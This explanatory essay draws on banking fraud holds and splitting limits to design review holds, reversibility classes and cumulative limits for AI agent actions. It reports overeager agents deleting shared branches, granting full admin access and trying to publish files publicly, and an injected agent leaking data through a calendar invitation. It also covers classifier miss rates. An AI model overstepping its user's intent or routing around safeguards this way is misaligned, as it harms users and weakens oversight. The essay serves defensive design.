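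A bank has to guess from a customer's habits whether a payment is out of character, but an agent's actions can be checked against the user's written instructions. Instructions are better evidence than habits, but people word them loosely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier that checks the agent's actions identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent.

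Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a programming agent that asks for approval less often after the developer has approved similar changes in the same part of a program, and more often after rejections. A logistic regression, the same kind of model as the simplest bank scores, combines 13 facts about each proposed change, such as its size, how much else it could affect, and the number of past approvals and denials.

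The test of Hedwig was small, with 11 operations and two invented developers. A language model judged which operations needed approval. For the cautious developer, Hedwig stopped at all four operations that needed approval and at two that didn't. For the permissive developer, no operations needed approval, but Hedwig still stopped four times.

An agent's track record can also become outdated sooner than a customer's, because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. After a replacement, the agent should start again like a new account, even if its name and login stay the same.

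### Adding reversibility

Rules for outgoing payments can mostly ignore reversibility because nearly all fast payments are equally final. An agent's actions vary much more. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort them into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
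| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The suggested policy has no timed holds. They would fit R2 best, and perhaps milder R3 cases, where asking the user every time would soon tire them.

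Relying on undo is an older idea. In 2024 Patil and colleagues built GoEx, which, according to *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), let an agent act and had a person check the result afterwards, with undo mechanisms and limits on the damage. *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy before any deletion, overwriting or change of settings, but notes that a copy cannot reverse effects outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which a developer can calculate before the agent starts. A single number for a whole task can mislead, though, because fifty harmless edits do not make up for one leaked password.

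*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people should judge an undo by its consequences. Restoring an old version of a file, for example, doesn't retract a release the agent has already published. Actions that are harder to repair need more review beforehand.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that an undo can do damage. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased her work in all eight trials. A method that merged the versions kept her work if she had edited a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person if both edits were on the same line. Closing a browser tab had no fixed class, because reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

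Where an undo does work, it can replace a hold, because it gives people time to notice a mistake without making anyone wait. If anyone in the office can restore a file within 30 days of its deletion, the deletion needs little or no hold. In the cost formula, the undo reduces the stakes, L. An undo becomes less reliable as other people build on the change, so cancelling an action before it takes effect still has an advantage.

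### How accurately models and rules grade actions

A person, a rule or a model has to assign each action to a tier before a schedule can set its hold. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators graded 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low risk or high risk. General-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 matched their grades less than 60 per cent of the time on average. After training on part of the data, a small model matched them 80 per cent of the time and identified 76 per cent of the high-risk actions.

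Those models are now old, but their typical mistakes are still instructive. They often rated the form fields in a passport application as high risk, although nothing happens until the agent clicks "Submit". They made the same mistake with a "Checkout" button that didn't complete a purchase. A schedule with these faults would hold the agent at several harmless steps in a single order.

*OSGuard* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, has labels for actions that are allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A model scores high on a label only if it finds most of the actions that belong there and is usually right when it applies the label. The most balanced model scored 0.85 on allowed actions, 0.80 on unrelated ones and 0.76 on unsafe ones. On runs where the researchers had added risks, no model averaged more than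 0.48.

Models seem to do better with a complete record of what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded recorded sessions on a seven-level scale, based on whether an action was reversible, reached other people or gave someone new access. Three 2026 models matched a rule-based grader on 86 to 97 per cent of 188 sessions, though half contained no harm and were presumably easy. All three failed on every chain of escalating actions, such as sending a document to an outsider and then deleting it. They graded that chain as if the agent had only sent the document. A hold schedule that rates each action separately has the same weakness.

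The results for Claude Code's classifier vary widely. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of 253 actions, in which auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

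Some of those misses probably occurred because auto mode lets the agent edit files in the current project without consulting the classifier. But auto mode still missed 70.3 per cent of the actions that did go to the classifier. The stress test varied how many things a request could affect and how risky the setting was, so its cases were probably harder than everyday ones. Designers of hold schedules should measure the error rate on their own agent's work rather than borrow either figure.

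One difficulty is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard cleanup command that deletes temporary files in one programming project and source code in another, depending on the instructions in a separate file. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed workspace, records the effects and passes the record to a model for review. If the model rejects the effects, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state.

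With Caper, 6.7 per cent of tasks in one set of tests ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8 per cent for each of six other systems. In another set, where tools concealed the harm, the figures were 7.8 per cent for Caper and at least 35.3 per cent for the others. Each dangerous task in that set had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless versions. The method suits files and programs, but a test in a sealed workspace cannot show how a recipient would react to an email.

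People disagree about grades as well. Waghmare and Sufi drafted grades for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample using AI suggestions. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Many differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. A designer should settle such questions in writing before grading starts.

A timed hold can make an overcautious classifier useful. Claude Code's classifier has a quick first stage that wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of harmful ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions, reducing false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raising misses to 17 per cent. If every action had to be either allowed or blocked, few users would tolerate having 8.5 per cent of harmless actions blocked. But if a first-stage flag led to a ten-minute hold, an agent with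 200 harmless actions a day would have about 17 false holds, or just under three hours of waiting. In return, somebody would have a chance to catch the harmful actions that the second stage lets through.

### Three actions that a crude score misjudges

Suppose a designer copies the banks too literally and scores each action by the money it moves, doubled if the recipient is new.

| Action | Crude score | Result | Likely harm |
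| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email a report that contains a password to an outside address | 0 | No hold | Serious, and nobody can recall the message |
| Give a contractor full control of the firm's cloud storage, with a one-line change | 0 | No hold | Depends on what the contractor, or a thief with the contractor's login, does next |
| Move £80,000 between two of the firm's own accounts | 80,000 | Needs approval | Almost none |

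The two free actions resemble incidents that Anthropic says its classifier stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

A better rule is to grade money, disclosure, permissions and reversibility separately, then set the tier by the highest grade. An average would let several low grades hide a high one. Waghmare and Sufi also choose their classes by the worst effect. Owiredu-Ashley ranks new access above disclosure, and disclosure above irreversible damage to the user's own files.

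The internal transfer needs a narrow exemption. The firm can list accounts it has verified as its own and let only a person change the list. Permission changes can follow the DBS rule for transfer limits, so that access is removed immediately but granted only after a wait.

Emails are harder to assess because a secret in the text may not be recognizable as one. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that ignores the wording. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the rule treats every message to an unapproved destination as irreversible. On recorded runs of an older model, it would have stopped all 29 attacks they could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based only on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. However, all 11 extra catches came from treating a website visit as a possible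 leak, which some designers may find excessive.

### A schedule for 200 actions

An office assistant might carry out 200 actions in a day. The counts and hold lengths below are invented.

| Hold | Actions | Typical contents | Total time on hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 170 | Reading emails and documents, writing private drafts, editing the user's own files with saved versions | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 22 | Replies to known contacts, meeting invitations to colleagues, edits to shared documents | 3 hours 40 minutes |
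| 2 hours | 6 | First emails to outsiders, an announcement to 140 customers, a £600 payment to a regular supplier | 12 hours |
| Until approved | 2 | Access to a shared folder for a contractor, a £4,800 payment to a new supplier | Depends on the approver |

The timed holds add up to about 15.7 hours. A flat ten-minute hold on all 200 actions would add up to 33.3 hours, including 28.3 hours on the 170 actions that need no hold. It would also hold the announcement to 140 customers for only ten minutes. The tiered total leaves out the two approvals, but they would have to take almost nine hours each for the tiers to cause as much waiting as the flat hold.

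Six actions account for more than three-quarters of the total hold time, so a wrong grade there does the most harm to honest work. Mistakenly putting ten ordinary replies in the two-hour tier would add more than 18 hours to the total.

Even 15.7 hours of holds wouldn't fit into a working day one after another, so they have to overlap. They can overlap because the agent can do other work while it waits. For example, six two-hour holds that start between 9.30 am and 2 pm all end by 4 pm.

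Different people and programs check the action at different moments:

- When the agent orders the action, ordinary software reads the recipients, amounts and permissions from the command and assigns the tier.
- Within a minute or so, a separate model compares the action with the user's instructions. It can move the action to a stricter tier but not a looser one.
- During a ten-minute hold, the action appears in a list with a cancel button, and the user may or may not look.
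- During a two-hour hold, the user or a colleague gets a message about that action alone.
- Just before release, the software checks that the facts still hold.

That last check matters because an action can become wrong while it waits. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screen, notes that an order can be correct when the agent commits to it but invalid by the time it reaches the application. The study tests delays of up to 40 milliseconds. During a two-hour hold, a customer may reply that she has already solved the problem, or somebody else may pay the invoice.

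The tiers also need different rules for when the user doesn't respond. After a ten-minute hold, the action can go ahead unless the user has cancelled it. After a two-hour hold, it should go ahead only if the separate model has run and found no problems. An unanswered approval request should expire, so that a user who was too busy to reply isn't treated as having consented.

On this schedule, a person has to read eight messages a day and can glance at 22 more. That is far below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

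Nobody seems to have measured how soon users notice an agent's mistakes, so the ten minutes and two hours have no more evidence behind them than India's one hour. The right length also depends on who is checking. A model needs only seconds to check an action, so if no person ever looks at the list, a one-minute hold would catch as many mistakes as the ten-minute one. If people do the checking, a two-hour hold that starts at 5 pm should usually carry over to the next morning, when someone is there to see it.

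### Where the comparison with banks fails

**Agents act much faster than customers.** A bank customer seldom makes more than a few payments a day, whereas an agent may get through 200 actions in minutes. If it misunderstands an instruction, it can write fifty wrong emails before the user has read the first. A hold is useful here because all fifty are still waiting when she finds out. But her queue can also fill up as a bank's does, only much sooner. One repair is to limit how many held actions can wait at once. With a limit of ten, say, the agent has to stop ordering such actions until somebody clears a few. (An agent can also split a large action into small ones, which calls for limits on totals.)

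**Later steps may depend on a held step.** A customer's payments are mostly independent of each other, but an agent may need a supplier's reply before it can fill in an order, so a hold on its email to the supplier delays the order too. If five steps each depend on the one before and each has a ten-minute hold, the task takes at least 50 minutes.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a hold that eases this problem by letting the agent carry on with other actions while one waits for a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system rejects the held action. For steps that depend on each other, the user could review the plan once instead. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. One hold on the plan could then replace the five, provided the plan names the recipients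 and amounts and the agent keeps to them. If the user cancels a step, the software should also cancel anything the agent has prepared on the assumption that the step would go ahead.

An agent that cannot finish a step may also try another way. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence had removed the email tool, and an agent influenced by planted instructions sent the material to the attacker in a calendar invitation instead. A hold should therefore apply to the recipient and the content, whichever tool the agent uses.

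**Some losses are hard to price.** The cost formula needs a sum for L, and few people could name one for a leaked salary list. They can often judge whether the leak would be worse than losing a given sum. Suppose holding an email for two hours costs the user £4 in delay, one such email in 1,000 is harmful, and the hold would stop half of the harmful ones. The hold is worthwhile if the harm is worse than losing £4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5), or £8,000. A manager who can't put a figure on the leak may still be sure that it is worse than that. If she isn't sure, the choice between the tiers probably matters less than she feared.

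**AI agents have little recorded history of harm.** Banks can train their scores on many thousands of reported frauds, while Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions to test its classifier on. Developers can invent more, but results on invented cases may overstate the classifier's accuracy. It missed only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented cases, all of them data leaks.

Nylas, which sells email software to developers, suggests that an agent should only draft emails, not send them, for at least 14 days while someone counts the ones that would have been wrong. A single error is reason enough to keep the human review. But an agent that writes 20 emails a day produces only 280 in that time, and even if none of them is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, or one bad email every five days.

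Past approvals are more plentiful, and Hedwig learns from them, but if a user approves 97 per cent of requests by reflex, her approvals are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. It would be safer to count only actions that somebody examined properly, or that nobody had to correct later. Until there is enough of that evidence, a designer can rely mainly on the stakes and reversibility of each action, which she can judge without knowing how often the agent goes wrong.

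**The agent may describe its action wrongly.** A bank can read the amount and account number on a payment order whatever the customer says the money is for. An agent may describe a deletion as tidying up, either by mistake or because it has followed instructions planted in a web page. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own messages and the output of its tools before passing the record to the classifier. When Anthropic left them in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

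Fixed rules don't solve the problem if the agent supplies their inputs. AgentMail, a vendor of email tools for agents, puts the decision to send or hold a reply in ordinary program code, so that nobody can bypass it by changing the agent's instructions. But the code relies partly on four risk flags that the agent's model sets. If the model fails to flag a reply that promises a refund, the code may apply its rules correctly and still send it.

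The tools' own labels are not much safer to rely on. Many tools connect to agents through a standard called MCP, which lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, the results differed from their draft grades for 118 of 481 tools.

The software that applies the hold should read the recipient, the amount and the permissions from the command itself, and test the command in a sealed workspace where possible. A request for approval should show these facts first, with the agent's explanation below them or left out.

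## Stopping split transactions and actions from avoiding a hold

A hold on single items above a threshold does not delay a large sum sent in small parts. India's April proposal would have delayed a ₹50,000 transfer by an hour, but not six transfers of about ₹8,333, because the Reserve Bank of India applied its ₹10,000 threshold to each transaction separately. Dividing a transaction or action like this, on purpose or by accident, is called splitting. The usual remedy is a cumulative limit, a threshold on the total over a period, an account, a recipient or a task.

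### Why small items escape

Designers exempt small items because every hold has a cost, however little money is involved. Suppose holding a refund costs a shop $10 in delay and staff time, and a reviewer would stop half of the refunds that are wrong. Holding a single $45 refund is worthwhile only if the chance it is wrong exceeds about 44 per cent, since $10 ÷ (0.5 × $45) is about 0.44. If one $10 hold covers 40 such refunds, worth $1,800 in total, the threshold falls to about 1.1 per cent.

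That second figure applies if the 40 refunds are right or wrong together. They often are, because a single misread instruction or convincing fraudster can cause all of them. If errors in the refunds were independent, the reviewer would have to check all 40, and adding them up would save her no work.

A scam can be split into payments below the threshold even if nobody involved knows about the threshold. UK Finance's totals for 2025 imply that a typical romance scam consists of about ten payments averaging £640. The criminal may ask for small sums only because the victim is more willing to send them, but payments of that size still avoid a hold that starts at £1,000.

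India's threshold was also based on figures from when there was no delay to avoid. Once the delay existed, some fraudsters would presumably have avoided it by asking for ₹9,000 at a time. The share of fraud losses above ₹10,000, 98.5 per cent, is therefore an upper estimate of the share the delay could have covered.

### What Regulation CC and Singapore's rule add up

Under the American rule on large deposits, a bank adds up all the cheques a customer pays in on one banking day. If she deposits three $5,000 cheques on a Monday, the bank can hold $8,275 until Wednesday of the next week. If she deposits one a day from Monday to Wednesday, no day's total exceeds the rule's $6,725 threshold, and the bank must release the last of the money by that Friday under the ordinary schedule.

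A customer can't avoid the hold by spreading cheques over several accounts at the same bank, even if some are joint accounts, according to the eCFR. But the bank starts a new total each banking day. Cheques are also hard to split, which helps the bank. A customer with one cheque for $15,000 would have to ask the person who wrote it for three smaller ones.

By contrast, Singapore's rule adds up withdrawals over the previous 24 hours, so the total doesn't reset at midnight, but it applies to each account separately.

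The published wording sets the limit at half of the account's balance, but neither the Association of Banks in Singapore nor OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* specifies when the bank measures that balance.

Suppose a customer with S$100,000 sends S$25,000 and then another S$25,000. If the bank compares the total with the balance at the start of the 24 hours, both transfers go through, because S$50,000 is exactly half. If it uses the balance just before each transfer, it holds the second one, because the S$50,000 total is more than half of the remaining S$75,000. In that case, splitting the payment causes a hold, since a single transfer of S$50,000 would have gone through.

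The first reading fits the aim of the rule better, which is to notice when someone is emptying an account. On that reading, here is what could leave an account holding S$400,000 without a hold, if each day's transfer comes slightly more than 24 hours after the last:

| Day | Balance before the transfer | Most that can leave without a hold | Total gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S$400,000 | S$200,000 | 50% |
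| 2 | S$200,000 | S$100,000 | 75% |
| 3 | S$100,000 | S$50,000 | 87.5% |
| 4 | S$50,000 | S$25,000 | 93.75% |
| 5 | S$25,000 | S$25,000 | 100% |

On the fifth day the balance is below S$50,000, so the rule no longer applies. An account that starts with less than S$100,000 can be emptied in two transfers. (The bank's other fraud checks, or the customer's own transfer limits, might stop any of these payments.)

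The rule still makes the fraudster's work harder. To get everything without a hold, he has to keep the victim deceived for more than four days, whereas she only has to believe a "safe account" story for one phone call. But if she splits the transfer, half of her money leaves immediately, without the warning to reconsider that she would have had if she had tried to send the whole S$400,000 at once.

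In CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*, Kelvin Law of Nanyang Business School predicted that people would make transfers just below the threshold, "say at 49 per cent". He also suggested that customers who wanted more flexibility could open another account and keep no more than S$50,000 in it. His prediction is plausible, but the new rule had not yet taken effect, so he had no data on transfers under it.

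His suggestion works because banks apply the rule to each account separately. The rule protects a customer with S$90,000 in one account, but not a customer with S$45,000 in each of two. Standard Chartered exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts at the bank. So does CIMB, which is outside the original seven banks but has a similar safeguard, according to its *Enhanced fraud surveillance measures may impact your transactions* (2026). The exemption spares customers a pointless hold when they rearrange their savings, but it also lets money move from a protected account to an unprotected one.

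Testing the combined balance would close that gap. But it would also let someone empty a small account without a hold if the customer had enough money in a larger one, so a bank that wanted both protections would need both tests.

Exemptions can let through payments that a hold based on a running total would otherwise catch. Singapore exempts recurring standing instructions, so a victim could set one up at the fraudster's request and the payment would count as routine. CIMB limits this by not exempting the first transfer if it is due within 24 hours of the customer setting up the instruction.

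### The limits in India's November draft

India dropped the one-hour delay, but its November draft would let customers cap the amount per transaction, the amount per beneficiary, and the day's total through one payment channel, such as internet banking. They could also set a daily limit across all digital channels, Panda reports. A payment above one of these limits would presumably be refused rather than held, but splitting poses the same problem for limits as it does for holds.

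Suppose a fraudster persuades a customer to send ₹50,000 to one account in a day, through one channel, in six equal payments. The settings in the table are invented, and each row assumes the customer has set only the limit in that row.

| Limit | Setting | Payments that go through | What the limit misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per transaction | ₹10,000 | All six | Any number of smaller payments |
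| Per beneficiary | ₹20,000 | Two (₹16,667) | Payments to several accounts |
| Per channel per day | ₹30,000 | Three (₹25,000) | A second channel, or the next day |
| All channels per day | ₹40,000 | Four (₹33,333) | The next day |

The limit per beneficiary is the strictest here, but criminals with a supply of mule accounts can avoid it most easily. It would also protect much less if it reset each day, and it's unclear from Panda's description whether it would. The limit across all channels is the hardest to avoid within a day, but also the most likely to block an honest customer who pays her rent, a school and a builder on the same afternoon.

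All four work only if the customer sets them before she needs them and does not raise them when a fraudster asks her to. Panda mentions a 24-hour wait for changes to the trusted-person arrangement but none for raising an ordinary limit. DBS's 12-hour wait for higher limits would be a sensible addition.

Splitting a payment can also avoid the trusted-person check, because its threshold applies to each transfer separately. If a customer wants her son to approve anything above ₹50,000, two transfers of ₹30,000 would go through without his approval unless she also had a daily limit of ₹50,000 or less.

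The bank would be responsible for two other totals. One is the first-day cap on a new channel, which a thief can't avoid by sending many small payments and which the bank could later raise gradually. The other is a "velocity limit", which restricts how many transactions, or how much money, can go through in a given time. Outlook Business' *RBI Issues Final Norms, Bars Mandatory Digital Banking for Other Services* (2025) reports that Indian banks may already set these limits.

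None of these totals would reveal that a hundred victims had each sent a small sum to the same account. The April paper's shadow credit would have addressed that, but the November draft omits it. Shadow credit would have begun once an account had received ₹25 lakh (₹2.5 million) in a year, or a lower ceiling chosen by the bank. The ceiling would have applied to every individual's account by default, but a bank could have lifted it for customers who documented their income or wealth.

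It was right to limit the total an account could receive, but the limit was probably too high to stop much fraud. An account could have received 300 payments of ₹8,333 before reaching it, or 13 fraudulent payments of ₹179,000, the average for frauds above the ₹10,000 threshold. A mule account that criminals abandon after a week might never reach the limit.

### Evidence that people respond to thresholds

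American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and federal law makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report, even if the depositor earned the money honestly.

The defendant in the Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) took $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a gambling debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank, buying a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. Each bank sold him only one cheque, so a daily total at any single bank would not have revealed the pattern. The court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

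Enforcement has also caught many people who were hiding nothing else. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money over suspected splitting, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten. A 2019 law now restricts such seizures to money that came from crime or was split to conceal another crime. A run of deposits just below a threshold is good evidence that the depositor knows about the threshold, but much weaker evidence that she has done any harm.

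Economists measure these responses by looking for bunching, an unusual number of transactions just below a cut-off and a shortage just above it. Until December 2014, a British house buyer paid 1 per cent tax on a price of £250,000 but 3 per cent on the whole price if it was a pound higher, so the extra pound added £5,000 in tax. Best and Kleven (2018), in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes*, examined all British property sales from 2004 to 2012 and found clear bunching below such cut-offs. They also found that when the government temporarily removed a 1 per cent tax, sales rose by about 20 per cent in the short run, partly because buyers brought purchases forward.

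A Czech study is closer to the decisions that staff make inside an organisation. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) examined a reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. They found that contracts then bunched just below those values, and that this manipulation tripled the probability that a contract went to a firm with anonymous owners. The harmful cases were therefore concentrated where the rule required less scrutiny.

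These studies strongly suggest that publishing a hold threshold would change behaviour, but a bank can't use them to estimate by how much. Avoiding a £5,000 tax bill is a much stronger incentive than avoiding a day's wait, and many honest customers would rather wait than work out how to divide a payment. Bunching also doesn't prove splitting. A house buyer who pays £249,999 has usually negotiated a lower price, and she can't split the purchase. To find splitting, a bank has to link payments by payer, recipient and time.

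Fraud also differs because the person who wants to avoid the hold isn't the one making the payment. A fraudster who asks for six transfers instead of one has to explain why, and each transfer gives the victim another chance to become suspicious. He may find it easier to get around a waiting period than an amount threshold. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* claims that fraudsters get past limits on new payees by having victims add the account in advance, but it gives no figures.

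### Forty refunds of $45

An AI agent often splits a large action without intending to avoid a hold, because it works through a list one item at a time. Suppose a shop asks an agent to handle complaints about late deliveries, and the agent refunds $45 to each of 40 customers. The shop holds only refunds above $100, so the agent pays out $1,800 without any review. If the shop also limits refunds to $500 per task, the first eleven go through, for a total of $495. The twelfth would bring the total to $540, so it waits for a person to review it. A limit on totals would also restrain an agent that split its actions on purpose.

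The twelfth refund looks as harmless as the others, so the request should also show the reviewer the eleven refunds already paid, the reason for them, and how many more the agent intends to make. Her approval should cover the other 28 up to a stated amount. Otherwise she will get 29 requests about the same decision and will probably stop reading them.

If the agent has drawn up a plan that names all 40 customers, it would be better to add up the refunds before issuing the first one. The shop then reviews the $1,800 once. It also avoids paying eleven customers immediately while the other 29 wait because they are further down the list.

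A total per task fits this case because all the refunds come from one instruction, and possibly one misunderstanding. But the total resets with every new task. If the shop sends the complaints to the agent in four batches of ten, each batch comes to $450 and no refunds are held.

A total per recipient would catch ten refunds to the same customer but miss one refund each to 40 customers. A total per resource counts everything the agent takes from one budget or changes in one database, across all tasks. In the example, a $500 daily limit on the refund budget would catch the four batches. A total per period covers all tasks and resources, so it is the broadest but also the most likely to combine unrelated work.

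The limits need different units for different kinds of harm, such as dollars for refunds, people reached for emails, and records for deletions.

The four batches might also go to four agents working at the same time. If each agent has its own count, each stays below $500, so they need one shared count for their principal, the person or organisation they all act for. Any helper agent they start should add to the same count. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh allowance by delegating.

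A shared count has to stay accurate when two agents use it at once. Suppose the total is $450, and two agents each check whether they can add $45. Both see that $495 is allowed, both pay, and the total reaches $540, which is over the limit. The software can prevent this by reserving the amount in the same step as it checks the limit, then releasing it if the action fails or the user cancels it. Actions on hold should also count toward the total. Otherwise, an agent can order any number of refunds during a two-hour hold without raising the total.

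In a large firm, a single count for everybody would be too crude, because a busy day in one department would hold up the rest. The firm could give each department its own limit and set a higher limit for the whole firm.

Different actions that have the same effect should count toward the same limit. For example, the agent could compensate the same customers with refunds, store credit, discount codes or free replacements. If the shop counts each separately, the agent can give away $495 in each of the four ways without reaching a limit, so the shop should count them together as value given to customers. Likewise, an emailed file, a shared link and a calendar invitation with an attachment all disclose a document, so they belong in one group.

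Deciding which actions to group, and how much each one counts, requires judgement. A $45 voucher may cost the shop $20, and some customers will never use it, but counting it at full value is simple and errs towards more holds. If the groups are too broad, the total becomes meaningless. For example, if a designer adds refunds, meeting invitations and file edits into a single "activity" score, an agent will be held mainly because it has taken many actions.

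### Ordinary batches and the length of the window

Cumulative limits cause false holds whenever honest work comes in batches. Payroll, a month's invoices and a newsletter all look like splitting because each involves many similar items in a short time. Singapore's rule on rapidly emptied accounts has a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, told Parliament that the rule had already inconvenienced legitimate customers and that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate.

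A firm can reduce these holds by approving a recurring batch in advance. It could hold the first payroll run, as CIMB may hold the first payment of a new standing instruction. It could then let later runs through only if the recipients are the same and the total is within, say, 5 per cent of the previous run's total.

The window, which is the period over which the software adds up transactions or actions, creates further problems. A fixed window is easy to explain but resets at a known time. With a $500 limit per calendar day, an agent can refund $495 at 11.50 pm and another $495 at 12.05 am without exceeding the limit.

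Wise, a money transfer company, can take up to six working days longer to process a transfer from certain balances if it pushes the customer's total for the day over a fixed limit of S$17,000. If a customer sends S$10,000 in the morning and S$8,000 later that day, the whole second transfer can be delayed. Had she sent the S$8,000 the next day, it would presumably have avoided the extra wait.

A rolling window always covers the past 24 hours, so it never resets. The software has to record the time and amount of each action, which is easy. The disadvantage is that the allowance returns in lumps. An agent that refunds $495 at 9 am can refund almost nothing more until 9 am the next day, when the whole $495 becomes available again.

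With gradual decay, each action counts for less as it ages. For example, the count after t hours without new refunds could be

new count = old count × e^(−t/24)

which falls by about 4 per cent an hour. After a count of $495, the agent can make another $45 refund once the count has dropped to $455, which takes about two hours. The software needs to store only the count and the time of its last update. But an agent that spends the full $500 immediately can spend roughly another $500 over the next 24 hours as the count decays.

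The table compares the designs for a $500 limit, after an agent has refunded $495 at 9 am.

| Window | When the next $45 refund can go through | Most that can leave in any 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar day | Midnight | $1,000 |
| Rolling 24 hours | 9 am the next day | $500 |
| Gradual decay | About 11 am the same day | About $1,000 |
| Rolling 30 days | 9 am, 30 days later | $500 |

The last row is too strict for most shops, but a limit over a short window misses losses that build up slowly. An agent that wrongly refunds $90 a day stays well under a daily limit of $500, yet it costs the shop $2,700 in 30 days. If the shop adds a second limit of $2,000 over 30 days, the refunds exceed it on day 23 and the shop discovers the mistake.

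When a limit covers a long window, earlier items can cause later ones to be held. Suppose the shop's genuine refunds are $60 a day, or $1,800 over 30 days, and one busy day brings $495, raising the 30-day total to $2,235. Even after somebody approves that day's refunds, the total stays over the limit and each ordinary day's refunds are held until the busy day drops out of the window. Removing refunds from the total once a person has properly reviewed them solves this. However, a careless approval would then erase the evidence of a mistake that builds up slowly, so the reviewer should see the whole month's refunds before clearing them.

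For most agents, a rolling 24-hour limit and a looser 30-day limit are a reasonable start. Decay is more useful where work arrives in bursts and waiting until the next morning would cause serious problems.

### Randomised thresholds

If people bunch just below a known limit, a designer can make the limit unpredictable. Suppose the shop sets a secret, random limit between $300 and $700 each day. Refunds totalling $495 in a day, which would never trigger a hold under a fixed limit of $500, now have a 49 per cent chance of triggering one.

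A random limit would delay some honest work. About one in 27 quiet days with $315 in refunds would face a hold, and no one could explain why to the customer. A day with $675 in refunds would escape a hold about 6 per cent of the time. People who need to plan around a deadline would probably find a random limit more annoying than a low one. A random limit also does little against innocent splitting, since an agent working through a list isn't aiming for a particular total.

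Randomness is better used for spot checks. If the shop holds a random 2 per cent of all refunds, whatever their size, there is a 55 per cent chance that it checks at least one of the 40. Splitting the same money into more refunds raises that chance, whereas it makes a threshold on single items easier to avoid. At the same rate, an agent that carries out 200 actions a day would have about four extra holds a day.

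A spot check works only if the reviewer also looks at the other refunds, because the one being checked is only $45. It can also come late, since in a long run of refunds the first check comes on average at the fiftieth, when the agent has already paid out more than $2,000. Spot checks can therefore supplement a cumulative limit but are a poor replacement for one.

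## Measuring whether a hold schedule works

The calculations behind a hold schedule start from guesses, especially about how quickly people discover problems. A bank or an agent's operator can replace those guesses with data only by keeping records for each tier.

### What to record

| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share held | Held payments as a share of all payments of that kind | One split payment counts several times |
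| Share cancelled | Cancellations by payers and by staff, with the time of each | Some cancelled payments were legitimate |
| Harm confirmed | Frauds among both cancelled and released payments, after several months | Victims of slow scams have not reported yet |
| Loss prevented | Money in the stopped frauds, less what the bank would have saved anyway | Other checks may deserve some of the credit |
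| Legitimate delay | Hours from order to release, including the longest waits | An average hides a missed house purchase |
| Complaints | Calls, formal complaints and compensation | Most annoyed customers never complain |
| Payments moved elsewhere | Customers who paid the same recipient another way | The bank can't see payments from other banks |

Some respondents to the FCA's consultation on payment delays wanted firms to report delays separately for each banking channel. This would show whether banks hold open banking payments more often than transfers from their own apps.

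### A worked example

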